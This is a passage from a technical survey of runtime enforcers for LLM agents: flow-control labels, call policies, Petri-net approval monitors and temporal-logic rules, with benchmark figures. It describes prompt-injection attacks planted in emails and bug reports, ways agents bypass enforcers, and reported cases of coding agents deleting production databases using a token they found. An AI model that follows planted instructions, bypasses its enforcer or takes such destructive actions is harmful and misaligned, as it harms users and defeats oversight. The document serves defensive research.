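| Notification emails contain only an event's time, location, title and description. They include private information, such as personal reasons for a change, only if the user explicitly authorises it. | All details of an event are private to people who do not attend it. Information derived from other information inherits the same or stricter limits. Each send_email call must exclude data that is private to the recipient. |
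| Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees. | Each update_event call must be directly followed by one send_email to every attendee. |

The first specification is an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. The second is a sequence rule, which ties one call to another.

Both translations alter the meaning slightly. "Promptly" becomes "directly followed by", which fixes the order of the calls but sets no time limit. "Private information" becomes every detail of an event that the recipient does not attend, so the program doesn't have to recognise that the title of a medical appointment is sensitive. A language model screening the email would have to infer this from the words, and could miss the disclosure or block a harmless message.

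The agent chose three o'clock because the appointment occupies the old slot, so the meeting's new time derives partly from private data. On a strict reading of the clause on derived information, the first specification therefore forbids the email that the second requires. Doshi and colleagues let the user confirm which information is private, which could resolve the conflict.

Their example goes from losses to behaviours without checking each tool against the four UCA types. That check would probably find more cases, such as the agent sending a notice even though the calendar has rejected the change.

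### Forbid, require, allow, ask

Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers, which an enforcer would apply to every call before it runs. The last column of this table matches their tiers to the UCA types.

| Tier | Calendar example | UCA types it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid (blocklist) | Private data must not flow into send_email. | Given; too early, if the refusal lasts until a condition holds |
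| Require (mustlist) | After each update_event, the agent must call send_email once per attendee. | Not given; too late, if the rule sets a deadline; kept up too long, if the required call is a stop command |
| Allow (allowlist) | The first notice to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary. | None directly, but it avoids delays while the agent waits for an answer |
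| Ask (confirmation) | The user must decide whether an email may include private information. | Given, when only a person knows the deciding fact |

Some enforcers refuse every call that no rule permits, so listing permitted calls in the allow tier also protects against calls that nobody thought to forbid. Catching errors of order and duration mostly requires an enforcer that keeps a record of earlier calls, as the calendar's sequence rule does.

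The tiers let developers choose how tightly to restrict the agent. The strict option that Doshi and colleagues suggest is to refuse every email after the calendar agent has listed the events. Under their milder options, the software could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, permit emails that follow an approved template without asking the user, or ask the user only about recipients outside the company. Asking about every call would achieve little, since people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

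For the office agent's contracts, only the ask tier can use the original constraint, because the owner may know that a lawsuit is coming, which no date in a register would show.

### Labels on tools and data

To apply the calendar's flow rule, a program has to know which data is private and which tools send data out. The optional annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools, were not enough for this in January 2026, so Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory tags, each consisting of a key and a value, for at least three properties:

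| Label | What it describes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether a tool can read, write or execute | send_email can write to the outside. |
| Confidentiality | Whether data is sensitive | The medical appointment is private. |
| Trust | Whether a tool's output is verified | An invitation from a stranger is unverified. |

Rules can then refer to tags instead of individual tools. One proposed rule blocks data tagged as private from flowing to any tool tagged as able to write externally. A tag can also have the value "unsure". If a tool can't determine whether a piece of data is personal information, the program asks the user.

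Each entry needs its own confidentiality label when list_events returns it. A single label for the tool would be too coarse, because list_events returns the appointment and the work meeting together.

The enforcer also relies on whoever supplied the labels. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a tool from an open market could carry false ones. Doshi and colleagues suggest limiting agents to trusted vendors or requiring certification, and they hope programs will eventually be able to verify some labels against a tool's code.

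Many tools may remain unlabelled for a long time. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can sit between an agent and its MCP tools and treats the results of unlabelled tools as unknown. The enforcer lets these results pass through intermediate steps, but when a later call depends on the missing label, it runs a procedure the developers have registered to determine it. If there is no such procedure or it fails, the enforcer refuses the call.

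### A search through all short runs

Doshi and colleagues tested their design with a formal model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains execution steps, tools and labelled messages. It defines a leak as a state in which private data has reached a tool that is not allowed to receive it. Alloy's analyser then searches all possible runs up to a fixed length for a leak.

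The number of runs grows quickly with their length. With three tools, and counting only the order in which the agent calls them, the number of runs of one to n calls is:

3 + 3² + … + 3ⁿ = (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 3) ÷ 2

There are 363 runs of up to five calls and 88,572 of up to ten. Different labels and messages multiply these numbers further.

Without any rules, the analyser quickly found runs that put private data in an external email. It found none once the model included the rules and steps such as a user's confirmation. Useful runs were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without a leak. This matters because a rule that blocked every call would also prevent every leak.

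The search covers only the modelled tools, in runs up to a fixed number of steps, so it would miss a leak that takes more steps. It also takes the labels as given, and no language model wrote the emails. A real email is free text, and a program cannot easily determine which parts of the conversation influenced it. Doshi and colleagues verified a model of the calendar agent and list an enforcer for real agent software as future work.

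### Rules on single calls

Other researchers have built and tested enforcers, mainly to stop attackers who plant instructions in tool results. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present one that checks the name and arguments of each call and refuses any call that no rule permits. Their running example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
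2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy expands to permit reading emails and posting messages.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to permit messages to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits send_email, so Progent refuses the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

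A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. This is one way to specify the minimum permissions for each task, as Carlucci and colleagues' first constraint demands. But planted text could also mislead the model that writes the policy, so a solver, a program that decides questions of logic, compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

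A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change would permit at least one new call and needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of the changes did.

AgentDojo is a widely used set of office, Slack, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded.

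The benefit is smaller for models that already resist such attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and in 0.5% with it.

Such rules would probably not have prevented the calendar leak, because a policy for rescheduling meetings has to permit send_email to colleagues. The enforcer would have to track where an email's text came from to detect whether it discloses the appointment.

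### Rules on the flow of data

An enforcer that tracks data gives each piece a label and calculates the label of anything derived from it. In Kravchenko and colleagues' version, a label consists of R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, its level of trust. When an agent combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result has the label:

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When a model combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Suppose the user and Bob may both read the calendar entry for their work meeting, but only the user may read the entry for a medical appointment. Once the calendar agent has listed both entries, only the user may read text that the model writes from them, so an email containing that text fails the check if it is addressed to Bob.

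The email fails even if it contains only the new time of the meeting. The model's text could depend on anything in the conversation, so a cautious enforcer treats it as depending on everything. As the conversation grows, the set of permitted readers can only stay the same or shrink. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of the basic method. The paper's system, FIDES, stores a tool's result in a variable whenever adding it to the conversation would make the label more restrictive. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

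CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) changes the agent more deeply. It derives a plan from the user's request, so text in a tool result cannot redirect the plan. A program called an interpreter then executes the plan and controls where the data may go.

### Security and lost utility

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) compared Progent, CaMeL and its own enforcer on the same AgentDojo tasks, 629 with a planted attack and 97 without.

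| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.5%. But it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for Progent and 68 for the undefended agent.

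The builders of one of the systems ran the comparison, and they had to adapt the released versions of Progent and CaMeL to AgentDojo. Their main runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. SecureClaw shows the agent reference numbers in place of sensitive values, and it also benefited from trusted code that translated these numbers back into the values the test expected. Without this translation, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 56.7% to 46.4% in a separate set of runs.

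Still, other studies have also found that flow rules greatly reduce utility. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that makes a plan before it acts. Adding flow rules reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.4% to 0%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting individual agents with CaMeL substantially reduced utility, while extending the protection to a group of cooperating agents generally caused a smaller additional loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for agents with flow rules and tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It found that some classes of task require softer defences, and its language makes designers state each exception explicitly.

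For many offices, stopping the last 0.4% of attacks would not be worth a drop of 24 percentage points in completed tasks. But AgentDojo's attack rates leave out one of the main benefits of a flow rule, which is preventing disclosures that involve no attacker, such as the calendar agent's disclosure of the appointment.

### Ways to continue after a refusal

Newer designs try to keep the flow rules while recovering some of the lost tasks. When SecureClaw blocks a call, it returns a safe alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending it. In Ma and Schmid's tests, this raised task completion from 70% to 86% on a sample of 50 tasks and from 40% to 66.7% on another sample of 30. Successful attacks did not increase in either sample.

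The enforcer by Kravchenko and colleagues searches for ways to make a refused call acceptable. The agent may have to complete another step first, a person or a fixed rule may approve that one call, or a trusted program may remove the private parts of the data. The agent can also read sensitive material in a separate branch of the conversation. That branch returns only an answer of a fixed form and leaves the main conversation's label unchanged.

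The calendar agent could use such a branch to read the private events and return "15:00". The answer would keep its own label, so sending it to Bob might still need approval. An attacker who has planted text in the calendar could also make the branch return a wrong time, because the fixed form restricts only the answer's format.

APPA also handles calls that read and send data in a single step. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. The conversation contains nothing confidential before the call, so an enforcer that checks only the current label would permit it. APPA calculates the label that the call would produce and refuses the call before the tool reads anything.

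In 1,320 test runs with the enforcer active, no attack succeeded, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. These runs used a security test called AgentThreatBench and a set of company workflows, so the percentages are not comparable with those from AgentDojo.

Another approach is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that an enforcer adds to a call from inputs that did not influence it. Its method estimates which inputs influenced the call, so that the enforcer can keep only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven alternatives, though its lead over one of them was not statistically significant. It kept the labels of almost all the data that carried attacks, and no attack got past a rule based on trust. However, the protection now depends on an estimate, which can be wrong.

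### Harm within the rules

An enforcer can apply its rules perfectly and still let a harmful call through if the rules permit it. Four of the 629 attacks in Ma and Schmid's main test of SecureClaw succeeded, all by using permitted actions. Three involved the wrong person or a missing check of the context, and in the fourth the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object.

Shi and colleagues do not aim for Progent to stop attacks that stay within an agent's permissions, such as planted text that causes a travel agent program to book one legitimate hotel instead of another. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before their tests, so the 1.0% does not cover them.

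More detailed rules can close some of these gaps, as the office agent's payment rule does by comparing the amount with the order. On Agent Security Bench, rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand reduced the attack success rate to 0%, compared with 3.9% for rules written by a language model. They had additional insight into the tasks, and a firm might not have such insight into its own tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that writing policies by hand is error-prone, and that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the policies being correct and complete.

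Flow rules depend in the same way on correct labels. To measure the effect of missing ones, Ma and Schmid deliberately left some private fields unprotected in 496 attacked scenarios:

| Private fields missed | Scenarios with a leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 17.1% |

In SecureClaw, treating up to 20% of harmless fields as private caused no leaks, and agents still completed about 82% of tasks. Marking too many fields therefore seems safer than marking too few, at least in this system, where an unnecessary mark only replaces a value with a reference number. In an enforcer that restricts the whole conversation, each unnecessary mark can block later calls.

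High accuracy per field can still leave private data exposed in many tasks. A detector that judged fields by their names, types and the privacy instructions found 99.2% of the private ones. Because tasks averaged about 45 private fields, the detector still missed at least one private field in 117 of the 996 tasks.

Doshi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by restricting their method to agents built for a single task. They argue that a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for precise safety requirements, and they accept less autonomy and usefulness for stronger guarantees. They add that in high-stakes settings the right choice may be to use no agent. The restriction excludes the coding agents that deleted the databases of DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and SaaStr, because such agents can run almost any command.

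Progent partly addresses this problem by writing a new policy for each request, which gives a general agent narrow permissions for that task. However, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task or a careless approval can produce a policy that permits too much. Every call must also pass through the enforcer. Users can run Progent as a separate program without changing the agent, but it then cannot check tools built into the agent.

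For the office agent, run_code is the hardest tool to restrict, because a rule that checks only names and arguments cannot determine what an arbitrary script will do. The firm could permit only scripts on an approved list and limit their arguments. This would block a script that arrived by email, and a limit on the cutoff date would stop the clean-up script from deleting ten more years of records than the owner intended. But the agent could not use run_code for anything else until somebody had reviewed another script and added it to the list.

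## Enforcing order, number and duration while the agent runs

When the office agent paid the same invoice twice, the two calls were identical. An enforcer that checks only the tool's name and arguments would either allow both or block both. To block only the duplicate, it must record what the agent has done and which permissions the agent has used up. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives two more examples of harm that can't be detected from a single call: a deletion that nobody approved, and a machine command sent too soon after the previous one.

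A stored note that the invoice is "approved" would not be enough, because the second call could rely on the same note. Gu and Zhu therefore treat an approval as something a call uses up.

### Approvals as marks that a call spends

Approvals are tracked with a Petri net, a diagram of how actions produce and consume resources. Its circles, called places, hold marks, and its bars, called transitions, stand for actions. An arrow from a place to a transition means the action takes a mark from that place, and an arrow the other way means it adds one. An action can occur only if every place it takes from holds enough marks.

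Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases software. When a person approves a release, one mark enters the place "approved", and each deployment takes one out. The number of marks in the place is:

marks left = marks at the start + approvals − deployments

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks. If it starts empty, it follows that:

deployments ≤ approvals

An instruction hidden in a bug report may lead the model to propose a deployment, but the enforcer blocks the deployment while the place is empty, however the instruction is worded.

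The extra place that enforces such a rule is called a monitor place. The same construction works for any rule of the form

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ b

where each n is the number of times an action has occurred, and the c's and b are whole numbers. The monitor place starts with b marks. An action with a positive c takes that many marks, and an action with a negative c adds that many. To limit an agent to ten web searches, for example, the place starts with ten marks and each search takes one. A finite automaton, which is a checker with a fixed number of states, cannot enforce the approval rule in general. It would need a different state for every possible number of unspent approvals.

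The designer has to decide whether a call uses up a condition or only tests it. A deployment should only test the condition "no release freeze is in force", because that condition still holds afterward. But it should use up an approval, or one approval would permit any number of deployments. Marks can also carry data. For example, the release agent's approval mark can carry a digital fingerprint of the approved software, so that the agent cannot use the approval for a different version.

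For the office agent's double payment, the mark would carry the invoice number, the supplier's account and the amount:

| Time | What happens | Marks for this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50:00 | The owner approves the payment of 4,800 euros. | 1 |
| 10:00:00 | The agent calls pay_invoice. | 0 |
| 10:00:30 | The call times out. | 0 |
| 10:00:38 | The agent calls pay_invoice again, and the enforcer refuses. | 0 |

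This prevents the duplicate, but it would also leave the debt unpaid if the first request never reached the bank. The net therefore needs another transition, which restores the mark when the bank confirms that the payment failed and can no longer go through. The rule becomes:

payments started ≤ approvals + confirmed failures

A timeout does not count as a confirmed failure. If the bank confirms neither success nor failure, the agent has to leave the matter to the bookkeeper.

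### Events that the enforcer cannot refuse

An enforcer can refuse the agent's calls, but not a bank's reply, a person's decision or a server failure. A call can be harmless when the agent makes it and still open the way to harm through an event that nobody can refuse. Gu and Zhu find such calls by working backwards through the states of the net:

1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an event that the enforcer cannot refuse leads to a removed state.
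3. Remove every state from which the agent can no longer reach an acceptable end, such as finishing the task or handing it to a person.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

The enforcer then permits a call only if it leads to one of the remaining states. No other safe enforcer that always leaves the agent a way to finish can permit more calls.

Their release agent plans a software change, has it tested and scanned for security flaws, gets a person's approval and starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and a state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. In the first realistic version of the net, the deployment system finishes a rollout automatically once the agent starts it. An incident may occur before the rollout finishes, and the enforcer can't prevent the incident or stop the rollout from finishing. Every state with a rollout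 under way is therefore unsafe, so a safe enforcer has to refuse every rollout.

A better rule cannot fix this, because the defect is in the deployment system. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into two phases, so that the agent first prepares the release and then publishes it with a separate call, which the enforcer can block during a freeze. With this change, only the two forbidden states out of 32 have to be removed, and the agent can deploy.

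Similarly, if the owner withdraws an approval just after the office agent sends a payment, the bank may still complete it. If the tool prepared the transfer in one call and released it in a second, the enforcer would have a later chance to refuse it.

### The price of a refusal

A model usually receives a refusal as an error message and proposes something else, which requires another model call. An enforcer that refuses as little as possible at each step can therefore cause more refusals overall.

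Gu and Zhu show this with an agent that can reach its goal directly or by way of a room. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b and leaves with probability 1 − b. At the start, it proposes entering the room with probability a and the direct route with probability 1 − a. The average number of model calls is:

- 1 + a ÷ (1 − b) if the enforcer lets the agent enter the room
- 1 ÷ (1 − a) if the enforcer refuses entry

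With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the agent needs 51 calls on average if it is allowed to enter the room and two if it is not. The room is safe, but an agent influenced by a planted instruction might keep proposing the forbidden action there.

The release agent poses a similar problem because it can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose that after the tests it tends to ask for deployment at once, with probability h, and otherwise proposes the scan. Before either check, it proposes each with probability 0.425, and after the scan it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. When it proposes the tests first, the enforcer has two options:

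- It permits them. The agent then needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − h) proposals to reach the scan.
- It refuses them until the scan is done. The agent then needs 1 ÷ 0.425 proposals to reach the scan and 1 ÷ 0.85 to return to the tests, or about 3.53 in total.

Refusing is more efficient when 1 ÷ (1 − h) exceeds 60 ÷ 17, that is, when h exceeds 43/60 (about 72%). One monitor place is enough to make the scan run first. At h = 90%, it reduces the extra refusals caused by premature requests from about 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

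The 43/60 applies only to this example, because Gu and Zhu chose the probabilities for illustration. They also assume that the agent's tendencies stay the same after a refusal, whereas a real model may adapt, repeat itself or give up. A wrong estimate makes the agent slower but not less safe, because the method only adds refusals to an enforcer that is already safe.

The test of planted instructions used a script in place of a language model. The enforcer prevented every unauthorised deployment, and the script completed every task because it went on to the next step after a refusal. With a simulated filter for malicious instructions, about 15% of runs had an unauthorised deployment even without planted instructions, because the script sometimes requested deployment too early.

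### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The safety proof applies to the net. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which it also holds for the running system, and they show how a system can fail if any of them is false. The office agent's cases are invented.

| Assumption | How the release agent's system could fail | How the office agent's system could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The net starts in the real initial state. | It starts with an approval that nobody gave. | It starts with a mark for an invoice that the bookkeeper paid yesterday. |
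| Each step in the net matches the real step. | The software records the deletion of the live database as the deletion of a test copy. | The software records a payment of 4,800 euros as one of 480. |
| The forbidden states include every unsafe state. | The designer forgot to forbid leaks of login details. | The designer forgot to forbid payments to a supplier's old account. |
| No relevant action or event bypasses the enforcer. | The agent deploys directly from a command line, or nobody reports an incident. | A script started with run_code contacts the bank directly. |

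The second assumption also requires the enforcer to process calls one at a time and each permitted action to take effect before any outside event occurs. Otherwise, the time-of-check flaw returns, because a freeze could begin between the enforcer's check and the release. For events from other systems, such as incidents, Gu and Zhu suggest that the enforcer query the source of the freeze just before it permits a release.

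To stop agents from bypassing the enforcer, they recommend running the agent in a sandbox and giving the tools' login details only to a trusted program. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because it found a token in a file. Even a perfect net would not have prevented this if the agent could still use that token without going through the enforcer.

The net also does not check whether the content of a permitted call is harmful. An approved message can still disclose a client's balance, so this method must be used with the rules on content and data flow.

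### Languages for writing the rules

Few firms will draw a Petri net for every agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or carry out an action chosen in advance.

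Later systems concentrate on the sequence of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules use words such as "before" and "after". In one example, an agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. A rule about sequence alone would let a customer log in and then read somebody else's order. Before a call runs, a solver checks whether it would break a rule, given what has happened so far. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

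*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's actions against rules written in temporal logic, where G means "always", F "eventually" and X "at the next action". ContrAgent turns each rule into a checker that updates its state after every action, so checks don't slow down as a session gets longer. It also searches the rules for conflicts. Each rule can state what the agent may rely on, such as a working authorisation service, so that readers of a violation report can tell the agent's error from a failure elsewhere.

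### Violations prevented, tasks lost and delay added

The three systems faced different tests, so the rows of this table are not a ranking.

| Enforcer and test | Safety, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 78.6%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks | Adds milliseconds |
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | Tasks without a rule violation: 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | Not reported |
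| Agent-C with Qwen3-32B, retail | Tasks without a rule violation: 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 333 → 480 seconds per task, averaged over retail and airline |
| ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven kinds of customer service | Forbidden requests blocked: 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% of permitted tasks | Adds 0.135 seconds to a task of about 2 seconds |

AgentSpec's robot results cover ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and spilled liquids. In a separate test, an agent received requests to run risky code. The category closest to the office agent's deletions, "delete sensitive files", had 30 cases, but the agent ran no code in any of them. The test therefore could not show whether AgentSpec's rule against such deletions works.

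Agent-C reaches 100% by design because it blocks every call that breaks a rule it has been given. The gain in completed tasks is partly due to how Kamath and colleagues define completion, since they count a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed the rules. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for their comparison themselves. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed more retail tasks than AgentSpec (53.3% against 37.4%) but fewer airline tasks (35.8% against 38.7%). In 17 retail tasks where the customer sought something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29% without protection and in none with Agent-C.

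Xiao and colleagues also compared ContrAgent with two common alternatives on the same customer-service tasks. Putting the rules in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden requests, but the agent completed only 64% of permitted ones. Having a second language model judge every call blocked 98% of forbidden requests, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. On permitted tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18%, while the agent under ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

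Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of that company's software. They tested planted instructions by replaying recorded sessions, in which the agent cannot respond to a refusal. These results are therefore less informative about lost tasks, and they don't show whether the agent would have recovered, given up or found another harmful route. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks in these recordings from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call, for example when the planted text only distracted the agent from its task.

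### Request identifiers and payment authorisations

Some dangers, such as duplicate payments, are easier to remove in the tools than in an enforcer. A payment request can carry a request identifier, a code that the bank stores with the result. If another request arrives with the same code, the bank returns the stored result and transfers nothing. This works whether the agent, a library or the network repeated the request, whereas an enforcer in front of the tool checks only the agent's own calls.

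Every attempt to make the same payment must use the same identifier. If the office agent's software creates a new code for each call, the bank treats the second call as a new payment. A code built from the invoice and instalment numbers, such as "118-1", stays the same across calls. The bank should reject a repeated code that comes with a different amount or account, and it has to keep the codes for longer than anyone might retry. The identifier does not prevent a duplicate if the bookkeeper has already paid the invoice by hand, because her payment has a different code or none.

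A payment authorisation limits the damage from calls that the identifier does not catch. It is a record from the owner that names the supplier, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The bank or payment service accepts a payment only if:

amount already paid + new payment ≤ authorised amount, and today's date ≤ expiry date

If the owner authorises 4,800 euros, a second payment of the invoice fails even if it has a new identifier. If the owner authorises 10,000 euros to avoid being asked again, both payments go through. The expiry date stops an agent from using an old approval months later, when the debt may no longer exist. Because the bank checks each payment, the limit holds even if a script bypasses the firm's own enforcer, provided the script has no other way to pay.

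### Time limits, expiring permissions and transactions

Neither Gu and Zhu's Petri net nor ContrAgent's "next action" measures time in minutes, so neither can express by itself that a job must end within an hour. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes checking agents with metric temporal logic, which can specify how much time may pass between two events, though a timer is enough for many jobs.

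The office agent's forgotten price script cost 144 euros a day for 20 days after the owner had bought the printer. If the server ended every such script after 24 hours unless the agent renewed it, the waste could not exceed 144 euros. This limit would hold only if the agent confirmed before each renewal that the owner still needed the script, rather than renewing it automatically.

Expiring permissions apply the same idea to access. The firm can give an outside accountant access until the last day of the audit, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it. A token that expired an hour after Crane created it would probably have been useless to the agent that found it at PocketOS. Access can also expire too early, for instance while the accountant is still working. A warning beforehand lets somebody extend it if it is still needed.

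Stopping the migration with a timer would be dangerous. Converting 12,000 records at 200 a minute takes an hour, so a 45-minute limit would leave 9,000 records in the new format and 3,000 in the old one. A database transaction avoids this by applying either all of a group of changes or none of them. If the agent, a timer or a power failure interrupts the migration, the database discards the unfinished changes and all 12,000 records remain in the old format.

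Transactions have drawbacks too. While the migration runs, other programs may have to wait to change the same records, so the bookkeeper might be unable to correct an invoice for an hour. An ordinary database transaction also covers only changes inside that database. If the script emails each customer about the new invoice format, discarding the database changes does not recall the emails. For effects outside the database, the designer has to provide a second action that makes up for the first, such as sending customers a correction, or have the script send the emails only after the transaction has succeeded.

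### Supplying a missing call

An enforcer can refuse the office agent's payment, but no refusal will send the message that the chair supplier is waiting for. Xiao and colleagues explain the difficulty with a rule of this form:

G(changed → F notified)

One rule requires a notice at some point after every change, so the agent breaks it only if the session ends without one. ContrAgent marks the notice as pending and reminds the agent at the end of the session. If the agent still does not send it, the agent has broken the rule, and ContrAgent can no longer prevent this by refusing a call.

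A stricter version requires the notice at once:

G(changed → X notified)

The enforcer can now refuse every other call until the agent sends the notice. Doshi and colleagues' rule that an email must directly follow each calendar update has this form. Such a rule cannot force the agent to act, because the agent can stop instead. If the email service is down, the agent also cannot do anything else, including telling the owner about the problem, unless the rule makes an exception for that.

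Something other than the agent therefore has to be able to act. AgentSpec's language lets a rule carry out a chosen action when the agent finishes, so a program could send the supplier a standard message with the order number and new date. If the rule sets a ten-minute deadline for the notice, a program with a clock can act once the deadline passes, even if the agent has crashed. When the message needs judgement, the program can alert the bookkeeper instead.

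A designer can also combine the two actions in one tool. If change_delivery_date updates the order book and queues a notice to the supplier in the same transaction, the agent cannot do one without the other. A separate program then sends the queued notice and retries if the email service fails.

### Stopping without causing harm

Ending an agent's run after repeated violations prevents the agent from correcting them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures of two to 50 required calls. In one setting, the enforcer blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance in five of the seven models. In another setting, the enforcer ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. This was the worst setting for four of the models, worse than no enforcement during the run. The tools only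 did arithmetic, so an abandoned run did no damage beyond the missing steps.

In the office agent's migration, an abandoned run can damage the records, so the enforcer must also check stop commands and have a program ready to restore the old format. For a longer job, the designer can divide it into parts that are each safe to stop after, and have the script check for a stop request between parts.

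Checking stop commands does not prevent a server crash, because no enforcer can block a crash. If the designer adds crashes to a Petri net of the migration and forbids any state in which the script has stopped with the records in mixed formats, Gu and Zhu's method does not allow the migration to start. The release agent had the same problem before its rollout had a second phase. Running the migration in a transaction solves the problem for the migration.

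## Approvals and stop commands as safety constraints

Some tool calls depend on facts that only a person knows, such as that the office agent's owner needs an old contract for a lawsuit. Designers often require a person to approve such calls, or let someone stop the agent. The agent is then both a controller of its tools and a process that people control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this double role for AI systems in general. Approving, refusing, changing permissions and stopping are therefore control actions, and each can be unsafe in the same four ways as a tool call.

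### Unsafe commands by people

This invented table covers two of the owner's commands:

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a call | He does not approve a valid invoice that is due today (H-3). | He approves a payment to an impostor's account (H-3). | He approves sending a contract before he has removed his private notes (H-2). | He leaves a standing approval for monthly invoices in force after the contract ends (H-3). |
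| Refuse a call | He does not refuse a message that contains another client's tax return (H-2). | He refuses the deletion of a useless medical file that outsiders can open (H-2). | He refuses a message after the agent has sent it (H-2). | He blocks all payments during a dispute with one supplier and forgets to lift the block (H-3). |

When an owner doesn't answer an approval request, the danger depends on how the software handles the pending call. A debt can go unpaid if the call waits for an answer, and a leak can get through if the call goes ahead after a time limit.

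Carlucci and colleagues list five control actions by the people above their coding agent. Each cell states when the command, or its absence, is unsafe:

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer kills the agent's instance (one running copy) | The agent no longer responds to chat. | It is working normally. | It has already refused several commands, or it is not yet clear that it is unresponsive. |
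| Engineer gives commands by chat | It is not doing the task as specified. | It is working normally. | It has already finished the task wrongly, or it is still processing. |
| Engineer changes its permissions | It has more permissions than the task requires. | Its permissions are appropriate. | It has already completed the task. |
| Safety team kills the instance | It is producing harmful outputs. | It is working normally. | It has already produced harmful outputs. |
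| Safety team replaces its output with a trusted model's | It is producing harmful output. | Its output is normal. | (blank) |

The table has no row for approving a command, although the analysis assumes that a person usually approves commands outside a permitted list. Constraints derived from these rows would therefore not cover approvals.

Carlucci and colleagues also examined who is given which powers in developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws. They found a named officer who may authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody named as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use. The companies may have assigned this authority internally. If they have not, a stop command could be missing because nobody has the authority to issue it.

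### A stop command that comes after the harm

The unsafe control action (UCA) in the fourth row is that the safety team kills the instance too late, after the agent has produced dangerous or harmful outputs. Carlucci and colleagues link it to three hazards: excess permissions, unverified outputs, and safeguards that do not match the model's abilities. They do not link it to the hazard on their list that fits best, an agent that acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene.

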